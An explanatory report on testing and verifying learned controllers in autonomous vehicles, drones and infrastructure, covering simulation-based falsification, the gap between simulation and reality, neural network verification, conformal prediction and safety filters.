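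Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. This explanation is partly fair, since dark junctions would have slowed human drivers anyway. But a large earthquake would cause the same problems and worse. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

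During the blackout, Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. It then promised an update that would let them cross junctions where the traffic lights are out "more decisively" (Smart Cities Dive, 2025). The cars would ask fewer questions before crossing, but each question was also a check on whether crossing was safe. How often a car should ask depends on how many other cars are asking, which a single car cannot detect.

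### Safety functions in a shared network

In *Death by AI*, Falco (2020) proposed that the network connecting a city's machines should supply this kind of information. He cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that accidents arise from interactions between components that have not failed. If so, making each car or drone safer on its own will not prevent some accidents. The machines also come from too many manufacturers to coordinate one by one, but they could all share the network.

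Falco's proposal goes against a long-standing design rule of the internet, the end-to-end argument. Under this rule, a network should mostly just carry data and leave other functions to the devices at either end, because those devices have more information about what they need and because a function built into the network burdens every user. The rule allows exceptions where performance improves enough, and Falco argues that safety is such a case.

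He sketches a network, separate from the internet, that would report data delays to machines, pass on the state of other machines nearby, guarantee that warnings arrive, detect conflicting commands, and help machines fail in a controlled way. In one of his examples, a dog with a connected collar is in the middle of a road. A car allows two seconds for the collar's position to reach it, but the network is congested and the data take three. If the network reports the delay, the car can slow down to compensate.

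Something similar might have helped in San Francisco, where a single trusted message listing the dark junctions could have replaced many separate requests for confirmation, though it would not have helped a car predict whether another driver was about to ignore the four-way stop. In Tolleson, a warning from the operator of the first drone or of the crane could have stopped the second drone. But if a shared network failed in the same power cut as the traffic lights, its safety functions would be lost just when every machine needed them. The network would also be an attractive target, since a false warning could stop a whole city's traffic. Falco offers the functions for discussion and concedes that their costs and benefits are unknown, and nobody has shown that the complete design works in a city.

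### Why there are no documented deaths

There is no well-documented case of a death caused by the learned autonomy of a civilian drone, or by a learned controller of traffic signals, a power grid or a water system. The reasons for this differ between drones and city infrastructure.

Delivery drones' clean record is partly due to the small number of flights so far. Amazon says it flies nearly 6,000 deliveries a day and has delivered hundreds of thousands of packages this year. If its drones were as safe per flight as commercial jets in 2022, which had 0.11 fatal accidents per million flights, they would have one fatal accident about every four years at that pace. A service ten times as dangerous would still have a better than even chance of completing half a million flights without a death. Luck has also played some part. The Michigan drone landed on a garage roof, and in February 2026 another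 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, and fell to the ground, as SlashGear's *Direct Delivery* (2026) recounts.

The records are also incomplete. The NTSB classed the Waco cable strike as a "non-action event" and did not investigate it, so the public has no official analysis of it to compare with the Michigan crash. Even a fully investigated case can be hard to find by cause. The NTSB filed the failed landing test of February 2025 under "Aircraft control - Pilot", although the flight was meant to test an automatic landing. Anyone using those categories to count autonomy failures would miss it.

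City infrastructure probably has few recorded incidents involving learned controllers mainly because few of them operate real signals, switches or valves, and those that do usually work inside limits that conventional equipment enforces. This supports keeping the limits, but it gives no evidence of how a learned controller would behave without them. Missing records are another reason. A police report on a collision at a junction describes the drivers and the colour of the light, but seldom the program that chose it. Indirect harm is even harder to trace. If a stalled robotaxi delays an ambulance, the hospital records the patient's condition but not the reason for the delay.

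## Searching for failures in simulation

A simulator lets engineers look for failures before machines are in use, when there are no accident records yet. It can run a controller through thousands of situations in a day without risking injury. To automate the search, engineers need a specification that a computer can check and a method for choosing which situations to try.

### From a requirement to a number

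Engineers often write specifications in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Each statement starts from a comparison, such as "distance at least the safe distance", and adds a condition about time. "Always" means that the comparison must hold at every moment of a stated interval, and "eventually" that it must hold at some moment. "Until" means that one condition must hold up to the moment when another becomes true. For a 50-second run of adaptive cruise control, the main safety requirement is

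always, from 0 to 50 seconds: distance ≥ safe distance

which the literature abbreviates to □[0,50] (d ≥ d_safe).

A computer can check this and return yes or no, but it can also calculate a safety margin, which measures how far the run stayed from violating the specification. For this requirement, the safety margin is the smallest value of (distance − safe distance) over the run. Suppose the safe distance is 5 metres plus the distance the car travels in one second, and the car in front brakes sharply. The first five seconds of an invented run might look like this.

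| Time (s) | Own speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Safe distance (m) | Difference (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 42 | 35 | 7 |
| 1 | 30 | 39 | 35 | 4 |
| 2 | 26 | 32.5 | 31 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 26.5 | 26 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 17 | 23.5 | 22 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 24.5 | 20 | 4.5 |

If the gap only widens after that, the safety margin of the run is 0.5 metres, so the car narrowly met the specification. If the car had been one metre closer at the three-second mark, the margin would have been −0.5 metres, which counts as a violation.

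For an "eventually" requirement, the margin is the largest value over the run instead of the smallest. "Eventually, speed at least 1 metre per second" has a margin of 29 here, because the car starts at 30. If a specification includes both requirements, its margin is the smaller of the two, again 0.5. This compares metres with metres per second, so the choice of units can affect which requirement determines the combined margin.

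### How the search works

Falsification is an automated search in simulation for an input that makes the system violate its specification. For cruise control, the input is the acceleration of the car in front, which engineers usually describe with a handful of numbers, each setting the acceleration at one point in the run. The search needs no access to the inside of the controller. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, set out a common version called simulated annealing:

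1. Pick a random input within the allowed range, simulate the run and calculate its safety margin.
2. If the margin is negative, stop and report the input as a failure.
3. Otherwise change the input slightly, simulate again and calculate the new margin. If it is negative, stop and report.
4. If the new margin is lower than the old one, continue from the new input. If it is higher, usually go back to the old input, but sometimes continue from the new one anyway.
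5. Repeat from step 3, starting afresh from a new random input now and then, until a failure turns up or the budget of time or simulations runs out.

The exception in step 4 keeps the search from getting stuck at an input that has a smaller margin than its neighbours but is still safe. The algorithm accepts a margin that is higher by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the search. It accepts a margin 2 metres higher 37 percent of the time at T = 2, but only about 2 percent of the time at T = 0.5.

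The safety margin guides the search. If each run were scored only as a pass or a fail, a run with half a metre to spare would score the same as one with 8 metres, even though the first is a better place to look for failures.

### Nine systems and four search methods

Engineers developed falsification for traditional controllers. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (Song, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) examines how well it works on learned ones, using nine simulated systems from seven domains. Three were driving assistants (adaptive cruise control, lane keeping and automated parking). The others were a chemical reactor, a rocket landing, an engine's fuel supply, a wind turbine, a steam condenser and a water tank. Each system came with a traditional controller, and the researchers trained alternatives by reinforcement learning.

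Each system had up to five kinds of requirement. In cruise control, hard safety is the distance rule above. Soft safety measures how far the car exceeds the speed its driver has set. Steady state requires the car to stay at least 0.2 metres beyond the safe distance for a long stretch, and resilience requires it to regain that buffer within a second of losing it. Liveness requires the car to reach 1 metre per second at some point, since a car that never moves could satisfy the distance rule indefinitely.

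The researchers first ran every controller on 100 random inputs. The traditional controllers matched or beat the learned ones on hard safety in seven of the nine systems. The exceptions were the condenser and the water tank, where the PID controllers overshot their targets and the learned controllers did not. The learned controllers did worse in automated parking and the wind turbine, which have several outputs or many requirements to balance. Song and colleagues suggest that a reward for meeting some requirements can overshadow the others.

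In every system, at least one controller never broke the hard safety rule on random inputs, so the researchers turned to falsification. They ran each of four search methods 30 times per controller, with up to 300 simulations per run. Besides simulated annealing, they used Nelder-Mead, which moves a small group of inputs towards lower margins, and CMA-ES, which draws inputs from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the most dangerous ones. The fourth, SOAR, fits a statistical model to the margins found so far and uses it to choose the next input.

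The table shows the number of trials, out of 30, in which each method found a violation of hard safety for selected controllers. TD3, DDPG and A2C are the reinforcement learning algorithms used to train the learned controllers.

| Controller | Nelder-Mead | CMA-ES | Simulated annealing | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, traditional | 3 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| Cruise control, learned (TD3) | 25 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
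| Cruise control, learned (DDPG) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chemical reactor, traditional | 28 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Chemical reactor, each of three learned | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fuel supply, traditional | 0 | 0 | 9 | 11 |
| Fuel supply, learned (A2C) | 30 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, traditional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parking, learned (DDPG) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Whether a search finds failures depends heavily on the search method. Simulated annealing and SOAR found no failures in the TD3 cruise controller, while Nelder-Mead made it violate the distance rule in 25 of 30 trials. The difference was even greater for the A2C fuel controller. Nelder-Mead needed about six simulations on average to make it fail, but simulated annealing and SOAR each ran about 9,000 simulations (30 trials of 300) without finding a failure.

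Song and colleagues conclude that existing falsification methods are not effective enough for learned controllers. Their counts support extending that conclusion to traditional controllers, because the methods disagreed about those as well. Nelder-Mead and CMA-ES never broke the traditional fuel controller, but the other two methods did. Across the cruise, lane-keeping, parking, reactor, fuel and condenser systems, at least one method broke 10 of the 18 learned controllers and five of the six traditional ones, so the counts don't show that learned controllers are generally more dangerous. No training algorithm was consistently safe either. DDPG produced the cruise controller that was hardest to break, but its parking controller failed in the first simulation of every trial.

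### Mixing the two kinds of controller

Because the two kinds of controller had different weaknesses, Song and colleagues also combined them in four of the systems. One hybrid picked a controller at random every 0.1 seconds or every second. Another averaged the two controllers' commands. A third switched depending on the situation. For example, when the error grew large, it switched to the controller that recovers better.

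They recommend switching controllers by situation, which did best in most cases when they considered all the requirements together. On hard safety alone, however, the averaging hybrid did better in their falsification tests. In cruise control, the four search methods broke the situation-based hybrid in 13 of 120 trials, compared with 6 for the averaging hybrid and 21 for the traditional controller alone. In the chemical reactor, they broke the situation-based hybrid in 25 trials and the averaging hybrid in one. The searches never broke the reactor's learned controllers on their own, so the situation-based hybrid's weakness probably came from the traditional controller or from the switching itself.

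Random switching between controllers worked well at intervals of 0.1 seconds but badly at intervals of one second. With the longer interval, the searches made the reactor hybrid fail in 90 of 120 trials and the fuel hybrid in 59, perhaps because each controller had time to push the system into a state the other could not handle. Very fast switching works much like averaging the controllers' outputs. Averaging is dangerous on the road when one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, because the average goes straight ahead. None of the four systems in the hybrid tests involved a choice of that kind.

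### Why finding nothing proves nothing

A search that finds a failure gives engineers an input they can replay, study and use to check a repair. If the search finds none, the controller may be safe or the search may have missed a failure, and the result alone doesn't show which. The zeros in the simulated annealing column for the A2C fuel controller are known to be misses only because another method found failures. For the learned reactor controllers, all four methods found none, so the controllers may be very good or the methods may all have missed the same weakness.

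Random testing has the same problem. If one input in 1,000 causes a failure, 100 random runs will miss it about 90 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A guided search does better when the safety margin shrinks gradually towards the failure, because it can follow the decrease, but it loses this advantage when the failure is abrupt. Suppose a perception network fails to detect the car ahead only when the sun is at one particular angle. At every other angle the car keeps a comfortable distance, so the safety margin doesn't shrink as the search gets closer to the failure.

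The search is also limited to the inputs and rules engineers give it. If they describe the lead car's acceleration with five numbers for a 50-second run, the search may never try two sharp taps on the brakes within three seconds. If the specification covers only the distance to the car in front, a run in which the car hits a cyclist can still receive a positive margin. A mathematical proof, where one is possible, covers every input in a stated set, but it also depends on the specification and the model of the plant.

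### Faster searches since 2022

One practical limit on falsification is computing time. Shi and colleagues ran 50 trials of a standard tool, PSY-TaLiRo, on a simulated car that had to keep its heading within 90 degrees of the road's direction and stay within 2 metres of the centreline. Running the neural network took up 79 percent of the time. So they replaced it during the search with a proxy program, a simple formula that roughly imitates it. For this car, the proxy was

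steering = 0.207 × heading angle − 0.313 × distance from centreline − 0.272

Synthify first tunes the numbers in the formula until its commands resemble the network's. It then searches for failures with the formula in control, and reruns any failing input with the real network. If the network does not fail, Synthify uses the false alarm to adjust the formula and continues searching.

When a specification combines several requirements, a search can keep finding the same easy failure. PSY-TaLiRo's 50 trials, for example, found only violations of the heading limits and never moved the car more than 2 metres from the centreline. Synthify avoids this by splitting the specification into its parts. Nine times out of ten it picks a part at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the lowest margin so far.

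On eight control systems, Synthify found a violation in every trial, while PSY-TaLiRo found one in 54.5 percent of trials on average. In the five systems where both succeeded, Synthify took 2.6 seconds to find a violation and PSY-TaLiRo took 33.2. Synthify also found violations of 84 percent of the separate requirements, compared with 35 percent for PSY-TaLiRo. PSY-TaLiRo found no violations in three of the systems, including one for lane keeping, so a tester who relied on it would have missed the failures that Synthify found there in every trial.

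The comparison is biased, however, because it includes only systems already known to fail. The researchers started with 15 systems and left out seven because those had never violated their specifications in earlier experiments. This makes sense for measuring speed, but it leaves untested whether the new method can find failures that nobody suspected. The controllers in the main tests were also small, with at most 1,200 neurons and 18 input numbers. A short formula can imitate such a network fairly well, but it is unlikely to imitate one that drives from camera images.

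Researchers have also begun to try language models as the search method, as in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026). Language models are attractive partly because they might use general knowledge of traffic to propose situations, instead of only adjusting numerical parameters.

### Are learned controllers harder to test?

*Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025) compares the structure of learned and traditional controllers in eight of the nine systems from the 2022 benchmark. The models are diagrams of connected blocks, built in the engineering program Simulink. In six of the eight systems, the learned version had more blocks and more connections. On average across all eight, it had about a fifth more of the blocks that the researchers considered central to control. However,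 the block count is a poor measure of the network itself, since a single block can contain thousands of trained parameters.

They then applied simulated annealing to three of the systems, with eight requirements in total. According to their text, the search found violations of seven requirements with traditional controllers and five with learned ones, but their results table lists eight and six. In the steam condenser, the search took 0.2 seconds on average to find a violation with the traditional controller and between 59 and 86 seconds with the learned ones.

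The researchers take this as evidence that learned controllers are harder to test. It could equally mean that they fail less often, because a search should take longer to find rarer failures. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to plant known faults in both kinds of controller and count how many the search finds.

The condenser also shows how much test results depend on the specification, so a report of "no violations found" means little unless it states the rule tested. In 2022, none of the four methods found a violation by any of the condenser's learned controllers. In 2025, simulated annealing found violations in 24 to 29 of 30 attempts, depending on the training algorithm. The 2022 rule allowed an error of 0.5 in either direction, while the 2025 rule confined the pressure to a range 0.5 wide. This stricter rule probably explains much of the change.

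A learned controller's limits may also be invisible in the diagram. In a traditional design, an engineer can often point to a block that caps the command, such as one that limits brake pressure. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, looked for such blocks in 62 controllers and found them in 32.3 percent of the traditional models and 12.9 percent of those using AI. They argue that the limits have moved into training, where a penalty in the reward discourages extreme commands without ruling them out.

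This concern is valid, but the percentages exaggerate it. Of the 31 AI models, 23 came from reinforcement learning and used the same standard wrapper, which has no limiting block. Four of the other eight had one. Among the traditional controllers, eight of the 11 PID controllers had a limiting block, but none of the six model predictive controllers did, although model predictive control can enforce limits within its own calculation. A model without the block may therefore still enforce limits, but a reviewer has to find them elsewhere in the design or test for them. Reviewers may not do this reliably, since 13 practitioners who examined a sample of the models rated limiting blocks as slightly more essential in the AI designs, even though the blocks were rarer there.

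### From the simulator to the test track

A violation in simulation shows that the model of the system fails. Whether the real car would also fail depends on how well the simulator represents the tyres, the sensors and other people. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of research on differences between simulation and reality, describes two ways these differences can mislead engineers. If driving is easier in the simulator than in reality, failures that would happen on the road never appear, which creates false confidence. A simulator can also create false alarms, and engineers then spend time on faults the real car does not have.

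*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) directly compares simulation results with track tests of a real automated car. The researchers searched for failures in simulation, then repeated selected scenarios on a test track. Two of these scenarios had been unsafe in simulation, and the car was unsafe in five of their eight track runs. In one run, it braked for a hesitating test pedestrian, then repeatedly inched forward until it hit the pedestrian. Among the scenarios that had been safe or marginally safe in simulation, 93.3 percent of the track runs were also safe, and the only unsafe run was in a marginally safe scenario.

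This is encouraging evidence that simulation can help decide what to test on a track, but the sample is small. Five out of eight is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 90%, and all eight runs came from only two scenarios.

The simulated and real distances also agreed less well than the verdicts. In one scenario, the simulated car never came closer than 5.85 metres to the pedestrian, while the real one came within 1.94 metres on its first run. In another, the closest distance varied between 3 and 14 metres across track runs. Part of the gap therefore comes from variation between real runs, which no single simulated distance could match. Engineers can allow for this by requiring a larger safety margin in simulation, because a simulated margin of 1 metre doesn't show that the real car is safe if the simulator can be wrong by 4 metres.

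Some failures may not appear in simulation. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared a small-scale self-driving car with its simulated counterpart and found failures of the neural network that only real conditions exposed. The real car also tended to follow its lane less accurately, probably because of changing light, friction and delays in its mechanical parts. Since real tests are expensive, the researchers suggest starting with scenarios that the car passed in simulation but in which the network was most uncertain, because those are the passes most likely to become failures on the real car.

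### How driving companies build their scenarios

A falsification tool needs a description of the situations it may try, and city traffic is much harder to describe than a lead car's acceleration. Self-driving car companies therefore start largely from recordings. In log replay, engineers run new software on the sensor data from an earlier drive and compare its decisions with what the car did at the time. The scene is realistic, but the recorded road users cannot react, so if the new software brakes earlier than the old, the car behind may drive straight through the simulated car. Companies address this by simulating road users that can react, often with behaviour learned from recorded traffic. They can then vary the speeds, positions and timing to turn one recorded near miss into thousands of related scenarios.

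Crash records are another source of test scenarios. In 2021 Waymo published simulations that reconstructed fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software. These situations are known to be dangerous, but people made the mistakes in them, and a driverless car may make different ones. For example, nobody would have predicted from records of human crashes that a car might pass a stopped school bus to get out of its way.

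The newest method uses a learned world model, a neural network that generates what a car's sensors would record next, given their recordings so far and the car's actions. The British company Wayve described one called GAIA-1 in 2023. In February 2026 Waymo announced a world model based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind program that generates interactive scenes. Waymo's model produces matching camera and lidar data, and engineers can describe a new scene in words or change the weather in an existing one. Waymo's examples included a tornado and an elephant, which its cars have probably never recorded.

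World models could reduce one part of the reality gap, because their images look much more like camera recordings than older computer graphics do. But a world model, like the driving software, is a learned system, and it is least reliable in scenes that differ most from its training data, which are the scenes engineers most want from it. A generated flood may look convincing even though the water has the wrong depth or reflects the lidar incorrectly. If a company trains its driving software and its world model on the same recordings, both may lack the same kinds of situation, and simulated tests will then miss the software's failures in those situations. This is another common-cause failure, which more realistic images do not remove.

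Companies can check a world model as the 2020 study checked its simulator, by staging some of the generated scenes on a track and counting how often the track and simulation results agree. This is feasible for a flooded street but not for a tornado. Engineers must also decide which scenes to request. Two months after Waymo's announcement, one of its cars drove into floodwater. The public record does not show whether Waymo had simulated a similar flood beforehand, so outsiders cannot tell whether the simulator was inaccurate or nobody had thought to try such a scene.

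## Mathematical guarantees and backup controllers

Falsification tests one input at a time, whereas in verification engineers try to prove that a model of the system meets its specification for every input in a stated set. They cover infinitely many inputs at once by calculating with ranges of values instead of single numbers.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every state that a system can get to from a given set of starting states. If it contains no unsafe states, the system is safe whichever of those states it starts in. Engineers can rarely calculate the set exactly, so they calculate a larger one that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the exact one.

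A simple example is a robot moving slowly towards a wall. The gap x starts between 1 and 2 metres, and a collision occurs if x is zero or less. At each step the controller changes the gap by u = −max(0, 0.5x), so the next gap is x + u. Many neural networks apply the function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, in every neuron, so this controller is a network with a single neuron. Because x is positive, u is always −0.5x and each step halves the gap. The range of possible gaps shrinks from [1, 2] to [0.5, 1] to [0.25, 0.5] and so on, so the robot never touches the wall.

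Interval arithmetic, the simplest method of calculating with ranges, records only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. For a gap x between 1 and 2, the command u lies between −1 and −0.5. Adding the two lowest values and the two highest gives [0, 1.5] for the next gap. In the second step, u lies between −0.75 and 0, so the next gap lies in [−0.75, 1.5]. That range includes negative gaps, which results in a false warning of a collision. The error arises because interval arithmetic treats x and u as unrelated, although u depends entirely on x. In the first step, the lower limit of 0 combines a gap of 1 with a command of −1, which the controller gives only when the gap is 2.

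### Tighter bounds

Better methods keep track of how the command depends on the gap. One such method, used in the free verification tool NNV3 (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), represents a range as a "star set", a centre plus adjustable steps in certain directions. Here the gap is x = 1.5 + 0.5a, where a can be anything from −1 to 1. The command is then −0.75 − 0.25a, and the next gap is 0.75 + 0.25a, which lies between 0.5 and 1. Because the same a appears in the gap and in the command, the calculation cannot pair a small gap with a large command. One step later the gap is 0.375 + 0.125a, or between 0.25 and 0.5, so the false alarm no longer occurs.

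The robot's neuron was easy to analyse because its input never changed sign. If the robot instead moves only when the gap exceeds 1 metre, then u = −max(0, x − 1). For a starting gap between 0.5 and 2 metres, the true range of the next gap is [0.5, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−0.5, 2]. The function now bends at x = 1, inside the starting range, so no single straight line describes it.

*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tool α,β-CROWN encloses such a bend between two straight lines. Over this range max(0, x − 1) never rises above the line ⅔(x − 0.5), so the next gap is at least x/3 + 1/3, which is never less than 0.5 and so rules out a collision. For the lower line, the tool can use any line s(x − 1) with a slope s between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives an upper limit of 2 for the next gap, and a slope of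 1 gives the exact limit of 1. The tool adjusts these slopes automatically to get the tightest result.

If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem, in this case at 1 metre. Below that the robot stands still, above it the robot moves to exactly 1 metre, and the function is a straight line in each half. The tool discards the parts it has proved safe and splits the rest again. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once, but the number of parts can double with every neuron whose input might be positive or negative. Fifty such neurons allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, so exact analysis of large networks is usually impractical.

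### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare verification tools every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the property or produce an input that violates it. The table shows some of the networks from the 2026 edition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

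| Network | Parameters | Input numbers | Average time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a simulated drone | 275 | 6 | Under 30 seconds |
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Aerospace image network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 1 hour |
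| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. This is real progress since 2017, when researchers first verified the ACAS Xu networks and single problems took between seconds and days, with some never finishing. But the 94 percent score is weak evidence of how well the tool handles large networks, because nearly a third of the problems concerned sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. The properties tested on the largest network were also modest, and some allowed only a single pixel to change.

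Driving companies seldom publish the size of their networks, but perception networks can have billions of parameters. A car with eight one-megapixel cameras takes in 24 million colour values at a time, about 160 times as many as VGGNet-16 does. Researchers have to simplify networks heavily to verify them. The competition's object detector, for example, is a cut-down version of the widely used detector YOLO and takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Proofs are therefore practical today for a small controller that receives a handful of numbers, but not for a complete driving network.

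Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then performs worse. One competition entrant trained such classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best classified 85 percent of the photographs correctly, but when every colour value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255, the verifier could guarantee the answer for only 60 percent. For changes of up to 8 steps, the better network classified 58 percent correctly, and the verifier could guarantee 35 percent. The verifier also ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each.

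Verification tools have bugs too. One entrant in the 2026 competition gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. The organisers would like every tool to eventually output a proof that an independent program can check.

When engineers round a network's parameters so that it runs on a car's smaller computer, a proof about the original network may no longer apply. NNV3 can include this rounding in the proof. Tumlin and colleagues tested a network that reads handwritten digits and let the parameters of one layer vary by as much as 8-bit rounding would change them. They could guarantee the classification of 69 out of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The remaining images may also have been safe, but the bounds were too loose to decide.

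### From one step to a whole journey

Most competition problems concern a single run of a network. In a control loop, the network runs many times a second, and any slack in one step's bounds loosens the next step's bounds. Automatic tools therefore usually cover a limited number of steps and slow down quickly as that number grows (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026, *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*).

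A proof for all future steps needs a set of states that the system cannot leave, which engineers call an invariant. For the halving robot, one such set is all gaps above 0 and up to 2 metres. Each step halves the gap, which keeps it in the set, so a robot that starts with a gap in this range never collides.

Daggitt and colleagues prove something similar for a car on a straight road in a crosswind. A neural network receives the last two readings of the car's sideways position and changes its sideways velocity. If the wind changes by at most 1 unit per step and the sensor is never wrong by more than 0.25, the car never leaves the road. They divide the proof into two parts. A neural network verifier first checks one property of the network, for all readings up to 3.25 units from the centre:

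|command + 2 × latest reading − previous reading| < 1.25

A theorem prover, a program that checks every line of a formal proof, then confirms that any controller with this property keeps the car on the road. Substituting the property into the equations of motion makes the car's next position a sum of four terms: twice the latest sensor error (at most 0.5), the previous sensor error (at most 0.25), the change in the wind (at most 1) and the network's deviation from an ideal rule (less than 1.25). The total is less than 3, so the next reading is less than 3.25, and the same argument applies to the step after it. Dividing the work this way means the network can be verified without a model of the road, and the theorem prover doesn't need the network's parameters.

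A controller may still be safe when an attempt to prove its safety fails. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, note that for sufficiently general systems no algorithm can decide safety in every case. They use the failed proof to repair the controller. Their method starts at the step where the calculated set of possible states overlaps an unsafe region, works backwards to a point where a different command would have avoided the overlap, and changes the controller only there. It succeeded on three small control tasks, including adaptive cruise control. But it requires a controller that divides all states into a finite number of cells and gives one command for each, and ordinary driving networks don't work this way.

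### Why cameras are the hard part

The robot and the car in the crosswind both receive a few numbers with a plain physical meaning, whereas a car that steers by camera receives pixels. To calculate that car's reachable set, engineers need a model that gives all the images the camera might record at each position.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to model a sensor. Formulas from optics are manageable but omit much of what happens to real sensors, such as stray reflections of a lidar's pulses. Neural networks that generate images can imitate more of these effects, but they are hard to verify at full size, and it is doubtful how well they represent the real world.

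The competition includes a small version of the second approach. A generator takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a picture of a car at that distance. Another network estimates the distance from the picture. Verifiers treat the two as one network with five inputs, which is far easier than treating every pixel as an input. The proof covers only the pictures that this generator can produce, so it does not cover foggy conditions if the generator cannot produce pictures with fog.

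Researchers can also start from a real image and prove that small changes to it do not alter the result. In one of the competition's tasks, the camera moves a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a car's vibration would move it. Proofs for larger changes are harder, and they still apply only to changes from a particular image. Nobody has a formula that separates all images containing a pedestrian from all images without one, so engineers cannot state the property they most want to prove. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists this limited range of properties and scale among the main obstacles to verifying networks.

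### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds the perception system's error without a camera model, using errors measured on past drives. Engineers record N drives for which they know the true distances, note the largest perception error in each, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. The error at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, is a bound that holds with probability 1 − α.

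With 99 drives and a desired probability of 95 percent, that is the 95th smallest error. If it is 1.8 metres, the largest error on the next drive will be at most 1.8 metres with a probability of at least 95 percent. This is because the next drive's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95 percent chance of being in the first 95. Engineers can then use 1.8 metres as the sensor error in a reachability calculation, just as the proof about the crosswind used 0.25 units. The resulting reachable set contains the car's true path with a probability of 95 percent.

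The method assumes that the drives are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Exchangeability is a strict form of the requirement that the distribution not shift. A company violates this assumption if it records its drives in summer and uses the bound in winter, or if it moves its cars to a new city. The guaranteed probability of 95 percent is an average over all drives, so if 5 percent of them take place in fog, the bound can be wrong on every foggy drive and the guarantee still holds.

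A single error bound for a whole drive is looser than most of the drive needs, because one bad moment determines it. The bound can instead be set separately for each moment, but errors at successive moments are linked, and a simple way of combining the bounds makes them very cautious. For all the bounds to hold over 100 moments with 95 percent probability, each has to hold with 99.95 percent probability, which requires at least 1,999 recorded drives. Geng and colleagues let the bound depend on the car's state, since images blur at high speed and lidar misreads some angles more than others. This made the reachable sets much smaller than bounds that varied only over time did, both on a standard toy problem with camera images and on a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar.

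Conformal prediction works for a network of any size because engineers only have to run the network, not analyse its internals. NNV3 uses it for networks that are too large for a proof, such as those that outline the lungs in X-ray images. But bounding very small probabilities this way takes a very large amount of data. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour for the most critical functions under ISO 26262, a safety standard for cars. To reach an α of 10⁻⁸ by the formula above, a company would need about 100 million recorded drives, or 100 million hours of driving if each lasted an hour. A conformal bound is therefore more useful as one of several layers of a safety argument than as the whole argument.

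### Safety filters

A proof made before a machine goes into service has to cover everything its controller might do. A safety filter has an easier task, because it checks only the command that the controller is about to give. It relies on a barrier function h(x), a formula that gives zero or more for every state x that the designers count as safe and a negative number for every other state. The filter lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero:

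rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

The designers choose the positive number k. If k is 0.5 per second, h may fall by at most 5 per second when it is 10, by at most 0.5 per second when it is 1, and not at all when it is zero, so it can never become negative. Among the commands that satisfy this rule, the filter picks the one closest to the learned controller's original command.

For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, h can be the distance to the obstacle minus the distance the car needs to stop. If the car can brake at 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance at speed v is v²/12. As the car moves and changes speed, h changes at a rate of −v − v × acceleration/6, and the rule becomes

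acceleration ≤ −6 + 6 × k × h / v

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and 100 metres from the obstacle, h is 66.7 and the limit is +4, so the filter does not change any ordinary command. At 60 metres, h is 26.7 and the limit is −2. If the learned controller commands gentle braking of −1, the filter changes it to −2, but a command of −3 passes through unchanged. When h reaches zero, the limit is −6, which means full braking. Full braking satisfies the rule whenever h is zero or more, so the car always has a way to meet it.

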